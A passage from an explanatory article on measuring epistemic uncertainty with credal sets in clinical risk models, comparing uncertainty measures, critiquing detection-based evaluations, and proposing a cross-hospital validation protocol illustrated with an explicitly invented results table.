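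Chau and colleagues used such curves to compare measures of uncertainty. They trained ten models on each of two tabular data sets and two collections of photographs. Their own measure is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of diagnoses. For the three hospitals with breathless patients, it is 0.30, the gap for heart failure. This measure did consistently better than the entropy difference and about as well as the generalised Hartley measure, an older alternative. Calculating it exactly becomes slow when there are many diagnoses, because each additional diagnosis doubles the number of groups. One minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the individual diagnoses gives a fast upper limit, which is also 0.30 for the three hospitals. This limit also did better than the entropy difference.

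Chau and colleagues also object that the entropy difference violates monotonicity, which requires that a set never count as less uncertain than another if its lower probability for every event is the same or smaller. The box and the convex hull of the three networks' predictions for a chest scan have the same bounds on every event, so they should count as equally uncertain, but their entropy differences are 0.28 and 0.25 bits. This objection is limited, because a set never has a smaller entropy difference than a set it contains. The measure's insensitivity near 50% matters more in practice.

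*Entropy Gap as a Measure of Epistemic Caution in Credal Sets* (Benítez, Mantas and Abellán, 2026) proposes a quantity with a similar name but a different purpose. The entropy gap is the highest entropy in the set minus the entropy of the observed frequencies, so it measures how much caution a method adds to the data. With two events in ten patients, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s=2$ has an upper probability of 33% and a gap of 0.20 bits. With 200 events in 1,000 patients, the gap falls to 0.003 bits. A contamination model that replaces one patient in six has a gap of 0.20 bits in both cases, because it replaces the same share of patients at any sample size. The gap helps an analyst compare the two methods, but it is zero whenever the observed rate is 50%, however wide the range of probabilities.

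Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the split of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts as a modelling convention. So when two models use different inputs, a lower epistemic score for one is not evidence of better knowledge.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can't observe the true epistemic uncertainty, so many of the neural-network studies tested whether predictions had higher uncertainty for unfamiliar images. Jürgens and colleagues note that recent work has questioned whether such tasks are a good way to evaluate epistemic uncertainty.

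The main problem is that detection depends only on the order of the scores. If every range became a hundred times narrower, the widest ranges would still belong to the same inputs, so the detection rate would stay the same while almost none of the ranges contained the true risk. The same is true of accuracy-rejection curves, so neither test can show that a set is valid. In Löhr and colleagues' results, l lowering the thresholds widened the sets but made unfamiliar images harder to recognise. The detection tests also use pictures of clothing or house numbers, which a hospital is unlikely to receive, and they can't reveal concept shift.

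Uncertainty could also help a hospital decide which outcomes to collect. Hofman and colleagues tested this by starting with 1,000 labelled cases and using each method to select 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. On tabular data, most methods did no better than an ordinary model with randomly selected cases. Selecting the cases where an ordinary model's two highest class probabilities were closest worked better than any of the uncertainty methods.

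### A test across hospitals and years

A group of hospitals could combine these checks in one test, using the protocol proposed below. The calibration tests and image benchmarks above did not include such a comparison.

1. **Hold out whole hospitals and later years.** The analysts leave out each hospital in turn, and separately leave out the latest year at all of them. A random split of patients would put every hospital in both the training and the test data. They choose the set's width, the treatment threshold and the subgroups before they see any results.
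2. **Give both methods the same local data.** The competitor is a single model recalibrated on, say, 200 patients from the held-out hospital. The credal method may use the same 200 patients, and neither method may use the rest.
3. **Delete values by a known rule.** Starting from complete records, the analysts delete 60% of negative D-dimer results and 10% of positive ones at the training hospitals. At the held-out hospital they reverse the percentages. A further rule should make deletion depend on the diagnosis itself, because considering every completion does not protect against that.
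4. **Report subgroups.** For each age group, route of admission and pattern of missing values, they compare the expected range of events with the observed number, and report the average width.
5. **Compare decisions at equal referral rates.** The credal method refers patients whose range includes the treatment threshold. The single model refers the same number of patients, those with risks closest to the threshold. The analysts then add up the losses among the patients whom each method did not refer, on the assumption that specialists do equally well with either group.

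A useful simpler baseline is the single model's prediction plus or minus a fixed margin. If these ranges have the same average width as the credal ranges and are valid equally often, the credal method's varying widths are not informative.

The table shows invented results for four held-out hospitals with 1,000 patients each. The losses are again 4 for a missed disease and 1 for an unnecessary treatment.

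| | Events expected | Events observed | Referred | Loss, credal | Loss, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 120–210 | 165 | 15% | 130 | 170 |
| Hospital B | 20–930 | 165 | 90% | 12 | 11 |
| Hospital C | 155–170 | 260 | 3% | 420 | 415 |
| Hospital D | 120–210 | 165 | 15% | 170 | 170 |

At hospital B, the ranges are valid but average 91 percentage points wide, so specialists have to see nearly everyone. At hospital C, the ranges are far too narrow, and the low referral rate could look like a success to anyone who didn't count the events. At hospital D, the ranges pass the check on events, but the single model does just as well when it refers the same number of patients.

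The ranges could be wrong for some patients even at hospital A, where the overall result was good. Suppose its 100 patients over 80 had 38 events when the ranges allowed for 12 to 20, while the other 900 had 127 events when the ranges allowed for 108 to 190. The totals would still match the table, but the ranges would be far too low for the patients over 80.

The deleted values can also show whether a model has learned the training hospitals' testing habits. In the earlier example, the risk of embolism is 44% after a positive D-dimer test and 4% after a negative one, and 40% of patients would test positive. Patients with a missing result have an 8% risk under the training hospitals' rule and a 36% risk under the reversed rule. A model that had learned the training hospitals' habits would give a narrow range around 8%, which would pass at those hospitals and fail at the held-out one. The range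 from 4% to 44%, which covers both possible test results, would pass in both places but lead to many more referrals.

Each held-out hospital counts as one result, however many patients it has. A method that fails at 45% of all hospitals would still pass at every hospital in a random sample of five about one time in 20. With a sample of 20, a method that fails at only 14% of all hospitals would pass at every one about as often.
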